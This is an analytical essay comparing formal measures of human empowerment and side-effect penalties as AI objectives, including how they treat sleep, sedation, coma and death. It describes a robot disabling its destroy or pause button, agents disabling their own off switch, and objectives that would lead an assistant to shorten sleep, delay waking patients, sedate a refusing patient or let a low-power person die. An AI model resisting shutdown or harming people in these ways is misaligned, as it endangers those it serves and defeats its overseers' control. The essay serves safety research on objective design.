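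Let b be the chance that a waking person falls asleep in a given hour, and g the chance that a sleeper wakes. The average spell awake then lasts 1/b hours and the average sleep 1/g. According to *On Capacity Regions of Two-Receiver Broadcast Packet Erasure Channels* (2014), the long-run share of time in the bad state is b/(g + b). If the person's waking capacity is C bits per hour, their long-run rate is

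R = C × g/(g + b).

For an average of 16 hours awake and eight asleep, the hourly chance of falling asleep, b, is 1/16 and the hourly chance of waking, g, is 1/8. The agent is asleep one-third of the time, so the rate on the grid is two-thirds of 2.32, or 1.55 bits per hour. Real nights vary less in length than this random model implies. A related model, the Fritchman channel, passes through several bad states in turn. With eight bad states lasting exactly one hour each, every night would be eight hours long. The rate would stay the same because the long-run share of time asleep depends only on the average lengths.

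The rate is zero if the sleeper never wakes (g = 0) and positive for any g above zero. The formula therefore separates sleep from death exactly, without depending on a long enough horizon. Varshney and colleagues make the same distinction between the death of a channel and wireless outages or letters lost in the post, which don't disable a channel permanently.

The long-run rate also ignores the person's present condition, because the influence of the starting state fades as the window grows. Someone asleep at 3 a.m. has the same rate as they had at noon, so an assistant would gain nothing by waking them that night, but it could gain by shortening their sleep every night. Cutting sleep from eight hours to seven raises the share of time awake from 16/24 to 17/24, so the assistant would favour the shorter night unless it lowered the person's waking capacity by more than about 6%.

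Any finite loss vanishes in an average over unlimited time, so a single temporary incapacity does not lower the average. Many people would want this result for an afternoon's sedation, but it also holds for a ten-year coma, provided that the coma ends.

Mortality is a more serious problem for this formula. If the model includes even a tiny chance of dying each hour, everyone's long-run rate is zero, as with channels that die. The designer can leave ordinary mortality out of the model, or replace the rate with the expected total over the person's remaining life. Suppose someone has 40 years left and is awake 16 hours a day. Eight waking hours under sedation would then reduce the total by about one part in 29,000, the same expected loss as from a 1 in 29,000 risk of immediate death.

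### Counting events instead of hours

The formulas so far count the hours asleep but are meant to reduce their effect. A designer can instead measure time in events. Varshney and colleagues describe a semi-Markov process, in which a system moves between states with fixed probabilities but may spend any random length of time between moves. Ignoring the durations leaves a sequence of states, which they call the embedded Markov chain. A designer who computes empowerment over this sequence uses the same formula, but t counts events, so a night asleep is one event however long it lasts.

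A day on the grid then has 17 steps, one for each of the 16 waking hours and one for the night. The night lowers trajectory empowerment by one part in 17, or about 6%, instead of a third. If the clock advances only when the person can choose an action, the night takes no steps and doesn't reduce the score. A dead person never reaches another choice, so their score is zero at every horizon.

The other way to change the clock is to start it when the person wakes:

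max I(A_d, …, A_(d+n−1) ; S_(d+n)).

This is endpoint empowerment over n steps, measured from the waking state. Someone on the grid has 7.18 bits over eight steps whether they are awake now or will wake in eight hours. The change still uses the standard mathematics of empowerment. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) already considers trajectories of fixed length in which the agent acts for only part of the time. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) notes that several existing descriptions of control can be recovered by varying the length of the action and observation sequences and the gap between them.

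Measuring empowerment from the moment the patient wakes gives an assistant with a short horizon a reason to restore the failed oxygen supply in the operating theatre. The patient has their full score if the oxygen returns and zero otherwise.

These clocks do not count how long the incapacity lasts. A month's sedation lowers measured empowerment no more than a nap does, unless the person wakes to fewer options because they have missed an election or lost a job. Moving or undressing a sleeper does not lower it at all if no trace remains by morning. An assistant that found a sedated patient easier to protect could also put off waking them day after day. No single delay lowers the measure as long as the assistant expects to wake the patient eventually, even though a patient it never wakes is as powerless as a dead one.

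A small discount on ordinary time would prevent this. At a discount factor of 0.99 per year, eight hours reduce the value by about one part in 109,000, while a ten-year coma reduces it by nearly 10%. The designer would then be choosing how much a lost year matters, since neither the channel nor the clock determines that.

### When nobody knows whether the person will wake

The formulas above differ most in how they handle uncertainty about how long incapacity will last and whether the person will recover. A sleeper's waking time is roughly predictable, but a coma may last days or years, or end in death.

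Effros, Goldsmith and Liang (2008) study composite channels in *Capacity Definitions for General Channels with Receiver Side Information*. In a composite channel, one channel is picked at random from a collection at the start and then stays fixed. The receiver knows which channel was picked but the sender doesn't. A coma fits this pattern if chance has already settled whether the patient will recover and an onlooker will be able to see the outcome.

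The Shannon capacity of a composite channel depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are. It requires that the receiver decode everything, so the worst possible channel sets the limit, however improbable it is. A patient with a 99% chance of recovery therefore has a long-run capacity of zero, the same as one with a 1% chance and the same as a dead person. Effros and colleagues call this definition pessimistic and compare it with less strict ones:

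- Capacity versus outage allows the message to fail with a probability of up to q. If q is 10%, a patient with a 90% chance of waking gets the full waking rate and a patient with an 89% chance gets zero.
- Outage capacity multiplies that rate by 1 − q, the share of attempts that succeed.
- Expected capacity is the highest average rate. When one outcome is full recovery and the other is death, it is the chance of recovery times the waking rate.

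Expected capacity suits an assistant best, because it rises steadily with the patient's chance of recovery. Effros and colleagues justify averaging for cases where someone uses the channel many times and cares about the total. A hospital with hundreds of patients is in that position. A single patient either recovers or does not, so giving them 30% of a waking score is a rule for making decisions and describes neither outcome.

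Empowerment over a finite window already averages in this way, because it is a maximum of mutual information, and mutual information is an average over the two cases when onlookers can see whether the patient has woken. The pessimistic result arises only when a designer instead uses a long-run capacity that requires reliable transmission.

The table compares the scores of two comatose patients, each with a 1% chance of waking on any given day. One is in no danger of dying and is certain to wake eventually, after 100 days on average. The other also has a 1% chance of dying each day, and so has an even chance of ever waking. Scores are percentages of the score of someone awake throughout, and ignore later sleep and any danger after waking.

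| Measure | Certain to wake | Even chance of waking or dying |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted, 0.99 per hour | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| Trajectory, 30-day window | 13% | 12% |
| Long-run rate, Shannon capacity | 100% | 0 |
| Long-run rate, expected capacity | 100% | 50% |
| Measured from waking, times the chance of waking | 100% | 50% |

Under discounting, removing the danger of death raises the score by only about a tenth of a percentage point, while waking the patient sooner can raise it far more. Suppose a drug doubles the endangered patient's daily chance of waking to 2% but triples the daily chance of dying to 3%. The chance of ever waking falls from 50% to 40%, but the discounted score rises from 3.4% to 6.2%, so the assistant would give the drug. An assistant that measured empowerment from the moment of waking would refuse it. That assistant would also see no benefit in a harmless drug that woke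 the safe patient in a week instead of 100 days.

Looking further ahead also increases the loss from any risk of death. On the grid, a 1 in 1,000 risk of immediate death reduces trajectory empowerment by 0.06 bit over a day and 20 bits over a year, while losing eight waking hours reduces it by 18.6 bits in both cases.

The last table compares the endpoint formula with the alternatives. Only two kinds of measure are completely unaffected by sleep: the long-run rate, when the sleep lasts a single night, and measures whose clocks skip the time asleep.

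| Formula | Eight hours asleep | Death | Coma of unknown length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint, horizon n | Loses eight of the n steps, which is 11% over 24 hours on the grid and everything if n is eight or less | Zero | Zero unless the patient may wake within the horizon |
| Discounted | Loses 8% at 0.99 per hour, 57% at 0.9 | Zero | Falls with the expected delay, so a long coma scores almost the same as death |
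| Trajectory, window T | Loses 8/T, or a third of a 24-hour window | Zero from the moment of death | Counts only the waking time expected within the window |
| Long-run rate | Loses nothing for one night, a third for sleeping every night | Zero | Full rate if waking is certain; otherwise zero, or the chance of waking times the full rate if the designer uses expected capacity |
| Event clock, night as one step | Loses one step in 17 | Zero | Loses one step, however long the coma, with the rest weighted by the chance of waking |
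| Clock that starts at waking | Loses nothing | Zero | Full score times the chance of waking, however long the coma |

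## Measures based on the goals a person can reach

Empowerment counts the outcomes a person can bring about, whether or not anyone would want them. Someone who can flip a dozen unconnected switches scores higher than someone who can reach only a bed, a kitchen and a telephone. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) instead consider a long list of goals, estimate how likely the person would be to reach each one if they tried, and combine these probabilities into a score in bits. The assistant needs the list, a model of how the world works, and a model of how the person would act in pursuit of each goal. It doesn't need to know which goals the person really has.

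### From a goal to a score

A goal is a set of states of the world. "The kettle is on" is the set of all states in which the kettle is on. For a given goal and starting state, the goal-attainment capability C is

- 1 if the goal already holds
- 0 if it does not hold and the game is over, meaning that the model ends there
- otherwise γ times the average of C over the possible next states.

C is therefore the probability of reaching the goal, discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay. With γ at 0.99, a goal that the person is sure to reach in three steps has C = 0.97. If they have a 90% chance of reaching it in three steps, C = 0.87.

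Individual power is the logarithm of the summed capabilities, each raised to an exponent ζ greater than 1:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ, summed over all the goals on the list.

Someone who can immediately reach any one of k goals has log₂ k bits, so the scale resembles that of empowerment. An exponent ζ above 1 gives more reliable choices a higher score. Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes, and another can choose between two coin tosses, each with its own pair of outcomes. With ζ = 1, both sums are 2. With ζ = 2, the sums are 2 and 4 × ¼ = 1, so the first person has 1 bit and the second has 0.

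The lamp switch shows how individual power differs from channel capacity. If "on" and "off" are the only goals and the discount is ignored, a switch that fails 11% of the time gives the person 0.66 bit of individual power but has a capacity of 0.50 bit. A switch that always does the opposite has a capacity of 1 bit. Its individual power is also 1 bit if the person knows about the fault and presses the other way. If they don't know, they never get what they want, so both capabilities are zero and individual power is minus infinity, the logarithm of zero.

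### Which axioms lead to the formula

Heitzig and Potham derive both formulas from axioms. They require that C depend only on the probabilities of possible courses of events, and that it be 0 exactly when the goal cannot come about and 1 exactly when the goal holds. For a goal that does not yet hold, C must depend only on the probabilities of C's possible values at the next step. This dependence must be continuous and increasing, and satisfy an independence condition from decision theory. These requirements still allow many formulas. Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest, the discounted probability, and call this choice pragmatic.

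The axioms for individual power determine more:

1. The score treats all goals alike, is continuous, and rises with each capability. When it ranks two situations, it ignores any goal that is equally attainable in both, and adding an unreachable goal changes nothing. Together these force a sum over goals of some function of C.
2. Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises the score, so the function has to curve upwards.
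3. Discounting every capability by the same factor never changes which of two situations ranks higher. This leaves only C^ζ, with ζ greater than 1.
4. When a person plays two unrelated games at once, their power is the sum of their power in each, which requires the logarithm.

To choose ζ, Heitzig and Potham compare a person who controls which of k outcomes occurs with a person who gets one of the k at random, each being equally likely. The first person has log₂ k bits and the second has (1 − ζ) log₂ k, so the two values are equal and opposite when ζ = 2. This argument is based on symmetry and gives little evidence of how much people mind unreliability.

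The list of goals must also satisfy a condition called coverage, which means that every possible state belongs to at least one goal. Whatever state the person is in, at least one goal already holds, so the sum is at least 1 and power cannot be negative.

### Sleep and drink

A sleeper reaches every waking goal d steps later. Each capability shrinks by a factor γ^d, each term in the sum by γ^(ζd), and power falls by

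ζ × d × log₂(1/γ).

For eight hours at γ = 0.99 per hour and ζ = 2, the loss is 0.23 bit, whether the person had 5 bits or 13. On the open grid, if every cell is a goal and there is no horizon, someone awake has 13.27 bits and someone with eight hours of sleep ahead has 13.04. The length of a step matters as much as for discounted empowerment. At 0.99 per minute, the same eight hours would reduce the measure by 13.9 bits.

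Goals that hold during sleep, such as being asleep or lying in bed, count in full, so sleeping could even score higher than waking. Suppose someone awake already satisfies all the waking goals and could be asleep within an hour. Falling asleep then adds 0.02 to the sum for each goal that involves being asleep and subtracts 0.15 for each waking goal. Sleep scores higher if the list has more than 7.5 times as many sleeping goals as waking ones, which no sensible list would have.

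A long coma lowers the score to a floor, because goals that already hold are never discounted. On the grid, a coma with 19 days left leaves 1 bit, and one with 40 days left leaves almost nothing.

Alcohol affects the score through the model of the person's behaviour. Heitzig and Potham suggest a rationality parameter β, with which someone choosing among k options picks the one they intended with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1). The paper shows that an assistant using this model would offer about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, whereas one maximising empowerment would offer as many as it could. With ζ = 2 and β = 3, the best menu has 19 options and scores 2.4 bits. If drinking lowers β to 1, the same menu scores −1.6 bits, and the best menu has two options and scores 0.1 bits. (Scores can be negative here because the only goals are the outcomes on the menu, none of which holds yet.) An appendix lets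 β vary with the person's state, which would give the assistant a reason to keep people clear-headed.

### What a dead person scores

Heitzig and Potham do not work through a case in which a human dies, in either the main text or the appendices. Their formula does give such a case a score, but it depends on the list of goals and on how the model represents death.

| Convention | Score of a dead person |
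|---|---|
| Nothing further happens, and one goal on the list is true of the death state | 0 |
| Nothing further happens, and eight goals are true of it | 3 bits |
| Time passes, every future state is a goal of its own, and γ = 0.99 | 5.65 bits |
| The list leaves out goals that already hold, and the person can reach no others | Minus infinity |

The case in the second row arises easily, because a list of everyday goals would include "the door is shut" and "the house is quiet". A living person can usually bring them about too, so such goals do not by themselves make death score higher than life. The exception is a goal that a particular person can reach only by dying, such as the end of an incurable pain.

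The third row follows from the definition of C, which counts goals that come about without the person's help. If a neighbour is certain to water a dead gardener's roses, the gardener keeps a high capability for "the roses are in bloom". In the extreme case, the model includes a clock and the designer treats each moment as a goal. The dead person then "reaches" every future moment on time, so the sum is 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50, while empowerment is still zero.

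The last row is the variant by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, which drops the coverage condition and excludes any goal that is certain to count as satisfied before anyone acts. The result still depends on which goals are listed. The variant also allows goals that cover a whole period, such as never entering a certain room, and these count as satisfied only when the period ends. A dead person satisfies that goal perfectly, and scores zero if it is the only such goal and there is no discount.

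Minus infinity causes no trouble in their paper, which uses individual power to compute a lower bound and replaces negative bounds with zero. But it would be unworkable in an assistant's objective, because any risk of death, however small, would outweigh everything else. Nearly every action carries some risk, so nearly all actions would tie. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the proposal, required a list of goals wide enough for every course of events to fulfil at least one, because a term in the objective could otherwise become infinite.

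### Adding up the moments of a life

An assistant also has to weigh one moment against another. Heitzig and Potham first combine everyone's individual power at a given moment into an aggregate, P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over people. For one person this is just ξ × I. Long-term power from a state at time t is then

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣ^(u−t) 2^(−ηP(s_u)))^ρ],

where the sum runs over every time u from t onwards, E is the average over possible futures, and γᵣ is the assistant's own discount. The parameters ξ, η and ρ set how strongly the score disfavours inequality between people, inequality between moments, and uncertainty. All three are above zero.

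Each moment contributes a penalty of 2^(−ηP), and L is high when the total penalty is low. For one person with η × ξ = 1, the penalty doubles with every bit lost, so the moments with the fewest bits add the most to the total. Two moments at 5 bits each give a total penalty of 0.06, while one at 9 bits and one at 1 bit, which have the same average, give 0.50.

If ρ = 1, the total from any state is that moment's penalty plus γᵣ times the expected total from the next state. If the game is over, there is no next state, so the total is that moment's penalty alone. The absence of later penalties greatly affects how death compares with life.

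The following figures apply the published formulas to one person, with η × ξ = 1 and ρ = 1, and are not results from the paper. The test in the 2025 version used η × ξ = 1.1, which gives nearly the same numbers. The discount γᵣ is 0.99, so the weights of all the steps in a very long life add up to about 100. Only one goal is true of the death state, so a dead person has zero bits and a penalty of 1 per step.

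| Course of events | Penalty per step | Weighted steps | Total penalty | Long-term power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life at 1 bit | 1/2 | 100 | 50 | −5.6 bits |
| Life at 3 bits | 1/8 | 100 | 12.5 | −3.6 bits |
| Life on the open grid, at 13.27 bits | 1/9,900 | 100 | 0.01 | 6.6 bits |
| Death as a lasting state | 1 | 100 | 100 | −6.6 bits |
| Death as the end of the game | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Death scores lower than any of these lives if it is a lasting state. If death ends the game, it scores higher than a life at 1 bit or 3 bits, so an assistant that maximised the score would have a reason to let such a person die. In that case, only a life at more than 6.64 bits, where the person can reach any of about 100 goals at every moment, scores higher than dying immediately.

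This follows from Heitzig and Potham's axiom that adding a final moment in which everyone has infinite power leaves the score unchanged. A moment that never happens therefore counts the same as a moment of infinite power.

They also suggest using the score as a limit on an assistant pursuing another aim. An action would be permissible only if it keeps the expected total penalty no higher than it would be if power stayed at its present level forever. Killing a person who has 1 bit passes this test if death ends the game, since the total penalty is then 1 rather than 50, but fails if death is a lasting state.

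The main text assumes that no state in the game recurs and that the game stops at a final state, but it does not specify whether a person's death is a final state. A designer can avoid the problem within these assumptions by representing death as a chain of states ("dead on day 1", "dead on day 2" and so on) that ends on the same date as the longest life.

The aggregate also depends on who is on the list of people. If ξ = 1, two people with 3 bits each have an aggregate power of 2 bits. If one dies and the designer removes them from the list, the aggregate rises to 3 bits, but if they stay on the list at zero bits, it falls to −0.17 bits. By the same arithmetic, a birth lowers the aggregate. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that problems of population ethics are likely to arise when the approach covers very many people.

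One appendix reverses the order, combining each person's moments into a lifetime score before combining people, with a discount that could reflect life expectancy. This formula also gives shorter lives higher scores. If two people both have 1 bit at every moment, the one with a discount of 0.99 has a total penalty of 50 and a score of −5.6 bits, while the one with a discount of 0.9, representing a shorter life, has a total penalty of 5 and a score of −2.3 bits.

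When death is a lasting state, the objective distinguishes sleep from death much more sharply than discounted empowerment does. For the person on the open grid, eight hours of sleep raise the total penalty by 0.75%, while death multiplies it by 9,900. To keep them awake, the assistant would accept at most about a 1 in 1.3 million risk of death, compared with 7.7% under the discounted formula of Myers and colleagues with the same γ of 0.99 per hour. The protection is weaker for people with less power, with a limit of about 1 in 1,000 for someone with 3 bits.

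The results for surgery also differ. Suppose again that an operation under a three-hour anaesthetic raises a person from 6.18 to 7.18 bits, now of individual power. Under the standard formula, the operation took 21.5 hours to produce a net gain. Here the patient's goals are only three hours away, so they have about 7.09 bits from the start and the net gain is immediate. The assistant would accept a risk of death of up to 0.7% for the operation, compared with 14% when it averaged empowerment over a very long horizon.

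### Pausing the robot and destroying it

Heitzig and Potham compare temporary and permanent loss in one case, but the loss is of the robot's help. A person has y bits of power while the robot is active and a smaller number, x, while it is inactive. The robot can enable or disable a destroy button and a pause button, which the person can press again to restart the robot. The robot assumes that the person will use each available button with a fixed probability per step.

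Each working button adds one bit, because it lets the person choose whether the robot stops. The person loses the robot's help for a while by pausing it and permanently by destroying it. Heitzig and Potham conclude that for most parameter values the robot disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working. The robot also disables the pause button if it expects the person to press it too often, or if the robot's help is worth too much. In their simulation, with y = 100, x = 90 and a discount of 0.99, the robot leaves the pause button working if it expects to be paused in less than about one step in 11.

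That threshold seems too generous. The proof computes the penalty for each moment by raising the power to a negative exponent, whereas the objective raises 2 to minus the power. With the objective's formula and η × ξ = 1, the pause button would stay on only if the robot expected to be paused for less than about one step in 1,000. If the robot's help were worth 2 bits instead of 10, the threshold would be one step in three. The general conclusion still holds, but a very helpful robot would tolerate much less pausing than the paper suggests. The proof also treats "destroyed" as a state that repeats forever, which is the safer of the two conventions for death.

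Heitzig and Potham offer only hypotheses about harm to humans, without formal analysis. They expect an assistant that cares about future power to provide the means of self-harm only if it believes that the person will most probably not use them that way. They expect it to be even less willing to provide the means of harming others, because the objective disfavours unequal power. Both expectations assume that serious harm lowers the score. If death ended the game, the death of someone with little power would raise the score.

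No experiment has tested these cases. The 2025 paper reports a simulation in which a locked door separated a person from their goal, a green square. In all five training runs, the robot, which did not know the goal, learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. Heitzig and Potham present this as a proof of concept. Nobody in the simulation could die, fall asleep or come to harm.

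### How goals and empowerment are related

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect individual power to empowerment through a third quantity, goal revelation. Suppose that a person has one of N goals, all equally likely as far as an onlooker knows. Goal revelation is the number of bits that the onlooker learns about the goal, on average, by watching what happens. It is at most log₂ N. The main theorem is a chain of bounds:

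floor set by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information from the person's actual behaviour ≤ trajectory empowerment.

If people usually reach the goal they pursue, an onlooker can guess the goal from the outcome, and the guess is right more often when their capabilities are higher. Fano's inequality, a standard result, turns this success rate into a minimum number of bits of information that the outcome carries about the goal. With two goals that the person reaches 90% of the time, the minimum is 0.53 bit. The goal can affect events only through the person's actions, so events cannot carry more information about the goal than they do about the actions. Trajectory empowerment is the most information that events could carry about the actions under any behaviour, so it is an upper limit on what they can reveal about the goal.

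An onlooker can fail to identify a person's goal because different behaviours lead to the same events, or because different goals lead to the same behaviour. Sleep is an extreme case of the second, since a sleeping person behaves the same way whatever their goals are. Goal revelation is therefore zero over a window that the person sleeps through.

The bounds work in one direction only, as two examples show.

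An assistant that maximises trajectory empowerment can leave a person unable to reach any of their goals. For example, a person stands in a hall with four rooms and a board of seven switches, and each of their four possible goals is to enter one of the rooms. The assistant can either lock the rooms and leave the switches working, or open the rooms and freeze the switches. With the rooms locked, the person can flip any switch or wait at each of three steps, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible sequences of events, or 9 bits of trajectory empowerment. With the rooms open, they can enter one of the four rooms at any step or stay in the hall throughout, which gives 13 sequences, or 3.70 bits. The assistant therefore locks the rooms, and every goal has a capability of zero.

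An outcome can reveal a person's goal without achieving it. For example, an interface gives a person what they want 90% of the time and otherwise fails in the same way whatever they wanted. Someone then swaps the wiring so that pursuing either of two goals delivers the other. An onlooker who knows about the swap learns 0.9 bit about the goal both before and after it, but the person's capability for each goal falls from 0.9 to zero.

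Both examples are extreme by design, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each. Each state was a table of probabilities linking eight actions to five outcomes, and each outcome was a goal. The state with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation in 57.8% of environments. The state with the highest floor, which in this setting is also the state with the highest individual power, had the highest goal revelation in 41.8%.

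The paper likens this agreement to a coin flip, but two unrelated scores would agree on the best of 50 states only 2% of the time. The state with the highest floor was also, on average, at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. The scores agreed less as the numbers of actions and outcomes grew, and the setting favoured agreement because it had no useless switches or swapped wiring. In ordinary conditions, empowerment is therefore a fair guide to whether people can reach their goals, but an assistant that searches for the highest empowerment may find a state where it is not.

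The paper also offers a way to monitor people's power in practice, using two statistics from logs of their interactions with a system: the share of windows in which people achieve the goal they were pursuing, and the average number of listed goals that a window satisfies, intended or not. Suppose the list has ten goals, people succeed 80% of the time, and a window satisfies 1.5 goals on average. People would then succeed 15% of the time by chance, and the gap between 80% and 15% guarantees at least 1.5 bits of goal revelation. This bound is also positive when a system consistently thwarts people, so monitoring must separately check whether they succeed more often than chance.

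Ruiz-Serra and colleagues disclose that a language model did the mathematical derivations under an author's direction and that other models checked them. The central chain of derivations uses standard theorems and is short enough to check by hand. They do not claim that any of the three measures is a safe objective by itself.

### High empowerment and no reachable goal

The person in the hall with locked rooms has 9 bits of empowerment but cannot get anything on the list. If "being in the hall" is the only goal added to meet the coverage condition, their individual power is zero. A dead person also has zero individual power if one goal is true of the death state. If death is a lasting state, an assistant that maximises individual power would have no reason to keep this person alive unless it expected one of the rooms to open later. An assistant that maximises empowerment would protect their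 life and keep the rooms locked.

Something similar could happen to the paralysed person who types with a single switch and has 8 bits of empowerment over eight steps. If the list contains only goals about where they are and what is in the room, and nobody reads the screen, their individual power is zero. If each text they could type counts as a goal, their power is 8 bits, ignoring the discount.

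The list of goals therefore plays the same role as the choice of sensors in empowerment, and it can cause the same problems again. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham propose, for one class of games, making every possible state a goal, so that nobody has to draw up a list. In the hall, the person could then reach 64 settings of the switches within three steps, which gives 6 bits of individual power. With the rooms open they could reach five places, which gives 2.32 bits, so the assistant would lock the rooms again.

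## Comparing with what would have happened and with what the person chose

All the measures so far score a person's condition regardless of how it came about. Someone who dozed off gets the same score as someone an assistant drugged, and a patient who asked for an anaesthetic gets the same score as one who refused it. A designer can separate these cases by comparing the person's score with what it would have been if the assistant had done nothing, or by treating a loss differently when the person chose it.

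### Penalties for side effects

The comparison with doing nothing comes from research on side effects, the damage that an AI system does incidentally while pursuing a task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use the example of an agent whose quickest route runs through a vase. At each step they give the agent

task reward − β × d(s; s′),

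where s is the state it has brought about, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets how heavily the deviation counts.

Their measure of deviation, relative reachability, starts from how easily one state can be reached from another. R(s; y) is calculated like goal-attainment capability, with the single state y as the goal, a discount γ for each step, and the agent following the best plan. The deviation is then

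d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0), summed over all |S| states y.

This is the average loss of reachability across all states. Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), replaces the states with a set of reward functions and measures how much the highest total reward the agent could attain under each one has changed. It counts gains as well as losses. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), this helps avoid giving the agent a reason to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities.

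Both methods measure what the AI system can still reach, as Heitzig and Potham point out, and not what the people around it can. The simplest way to adapt them is to use the person's empowerment, E:

loss = max(E(s′) − E(s), 0).

Krakovna and colleagues considered a penalty of this kind for the agent's own empowerment and found that it can miss losses, because empowerment can stay the same when an action makes one state unreachable and opens up another. An assistant could lock someone out of their kitchen and unlock a storeroom of the same size without penalty. Relative reachability, calculated for the person, would count the loss of the kitchen.

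Relative reachability offers another way to separate sleep from death. With γ = 1, a state counts as fully reachable if the person can get there, however long it takes, so sleep causes no loss. If the person lives in a 100-cell maze and death is one further state, dying removes 100 of 101 reachable states, a loss of 99%. But a ten-year coma that is certain to end also causes no loss. If the states include the date, sedation causes a permanent loss, because someone who sleeps through Saturday can never reach "at the wedding on Saturday".

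### Which alternative to compare with

The obvious baseline is the state of the world when the assistant was switched on. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can no longer be reached. Agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty therefore took the sushi off the belt, although this did not help with their task. An assistant switched on at noon would have the same reason to stop a person from falling asleep at night, unless γ = 1.

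A better baseline is the world in which the assistant never acts. The customer eats and the person falls asleep in that world too, so neither event adds to the penalty. But this baseline can make an agent undo its own good work. In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt that was carrying it to destruction. Some versions of the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put it back. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so the agent was penalized for every step on which it was whole.

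Turner and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing at that step only, a baseline called stepwise inaction. This penalizes each action once and never penalizes doing nothing. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, agents using either relative reachability or attainable utility with this baseline avoided all the unwanted behaviour. The experiments used small grid worlds and gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. The exact calculation is too slow for much larger environments.

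The stepwise comparison can distinguish ordinary sleep from sedation for a person on the grid with an eight-hour horizon, which the standard formula could not do. If the person falls asleep for the night whether or not the assistant acts, their score is zero in both cases, so the loss is zero. If the assistant sedates them for eight hours when they would have stayed awake, the loss is 7.18 bits.

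Comparing with what would have happened helps only if the assistant has some other task and counts losses alone. Suppose again that a person at 11 p.m. will have 3 bits of empowerment if the assistant starts a conversation, and zero if it turns down the lights or does nothing. An assistant that maximises the difference from doing nothing scores these actions at 3, 0 and 0, so it starts the conversation. Subtracting the same baseline from every option does not change their ranking. If the assistant counts only losses, all three actions score zero and it has no reason to keep the person awake.

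### A delayed sedative, a dying person and a requested anaesthetic

Suppose an assistant measures people's empowerment over a two-hour horizon, and at 6 p.m. it slips a capsule into someone's tea that makes them sleep from 9 p.m. to 5 a.m. Just after 6 p.m. the person has 3.70 bits of empowerment with or without the capsule, so there is no loss. At 9 p.m. the assistant compares its latest action with doing nothing, but the capsule is already in the person's body, so they fall asleep in either case. The assistant is never penalized for the sedation. An eight-hour horizon would have shown the loss just after 6 p.m., because the person can move for only three hours before falling asleep and can reach 25 cells instead of 145.

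Krakovna and colleagues describe the same problem with an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt. They solve it by letting both worlds continue with the agent idle and comparing them at every later step. If each hour counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, the average loss from the capsule with this method is 0.27 bit out of 3.70. If the capsule killed the person at 9 p.m., the average loss would be 3.66 bits. Turner and colleagues compare the two worlds at a single later time, which is easier to compute but misses anything that happens afterwards.

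If a person will die within minutes unless the assistant helps, their baseline score is zero. Neither doing nothing nor rescuing them involves a loss, so the penalty gives the assistant no reason to attempt a rescue. If the penalty counts changes in both directions, as attainable utility preservation does, saving someone who then has 7.18 bits is penalized as much as killing someone who has 7.18 bits. With the baseline in which the assistant never acts, the assistant would continue to be penalized for every hour that the person stayed alive.

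Counting only losses also has a drawback. Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability and attainable utility agents that could disable their own off switch. With the never-acted baseline, the agents disabled it if they counted only losses and left it alone if they counted gains too. The researchers add that penalising gains can impede an agent's ability to make desirable changes.

Using inaction as the baseline is dangerous when a person depends on the assistant. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. Doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Likewise, if an assistant runs a patient's ventilator so carelessly that the patient recovers with 5.36 bits instead of 7.18, the baseline is still the patient's death, so the assistant gets no penalty. The designer would need a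 better default than doing nothing, such as keeping the ventilator at the prescribed setting. Krakovna and colleagues warn that such defaults are hard to define in general.

The third case is a patient who asks for an anaesthetic. The patient would stay awake if the assistant did nothing, so giving the anaesthetic counts as a loss. For two hours of sedation, the loss is 0.77 bit over an eight-hour horizon, whether the patient asked for it, refused it or never knew about it. The stepwise comparison therefore counts no loss when the person has a lie-in or pours their own drink, but it does count one when the assistant pours the drink for them.

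Krakovna and colleagues address intended damage with the example of an agent that must break eggs to make an omelette, where the reward for the omelette is large enough to outweigh the penalty for the eggs. The reward for a successful operation could likewise outweigh the loss of 0.77 bit. But that reward does not depend on consent, so an assistant rewarded for completed operations would also have an incentive to sedate a patient who had refused.

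Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, trace the main problems with impact penalties to basic design decisions. They conclude that early results seem promising but important challenges remain.

### General and specific abilities

Philosophers distinguish between what the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry on abilities calls general and specific abilities, and this distinction fits the sleeper. A sleeping pianist has the general ability to play the piano, since she has the skill and will have it in the morning. She lacks the specific ability, because nothing she could do in her present state would produce any music.

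Endpoint empowerment measures specific ability when the model includes only the actions that a person can select in their present condition. The clock that starts at waking, from the section on alternative formulas, comes close to measuring general ability. A designer could go further and compute everyone's score as if they were awake, sober and free to move:

general empowerment = E(the person's state, with any temporary condition removed).

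Sleep, sedation and drunkenness would then not reduce a person's measured empowerment, and it would still be zero after death. The difficulty is deciding which conditions are temporary. If the designer removed an irreversible coma, the calculation would treat a comatose pianist as a skilled pianist.

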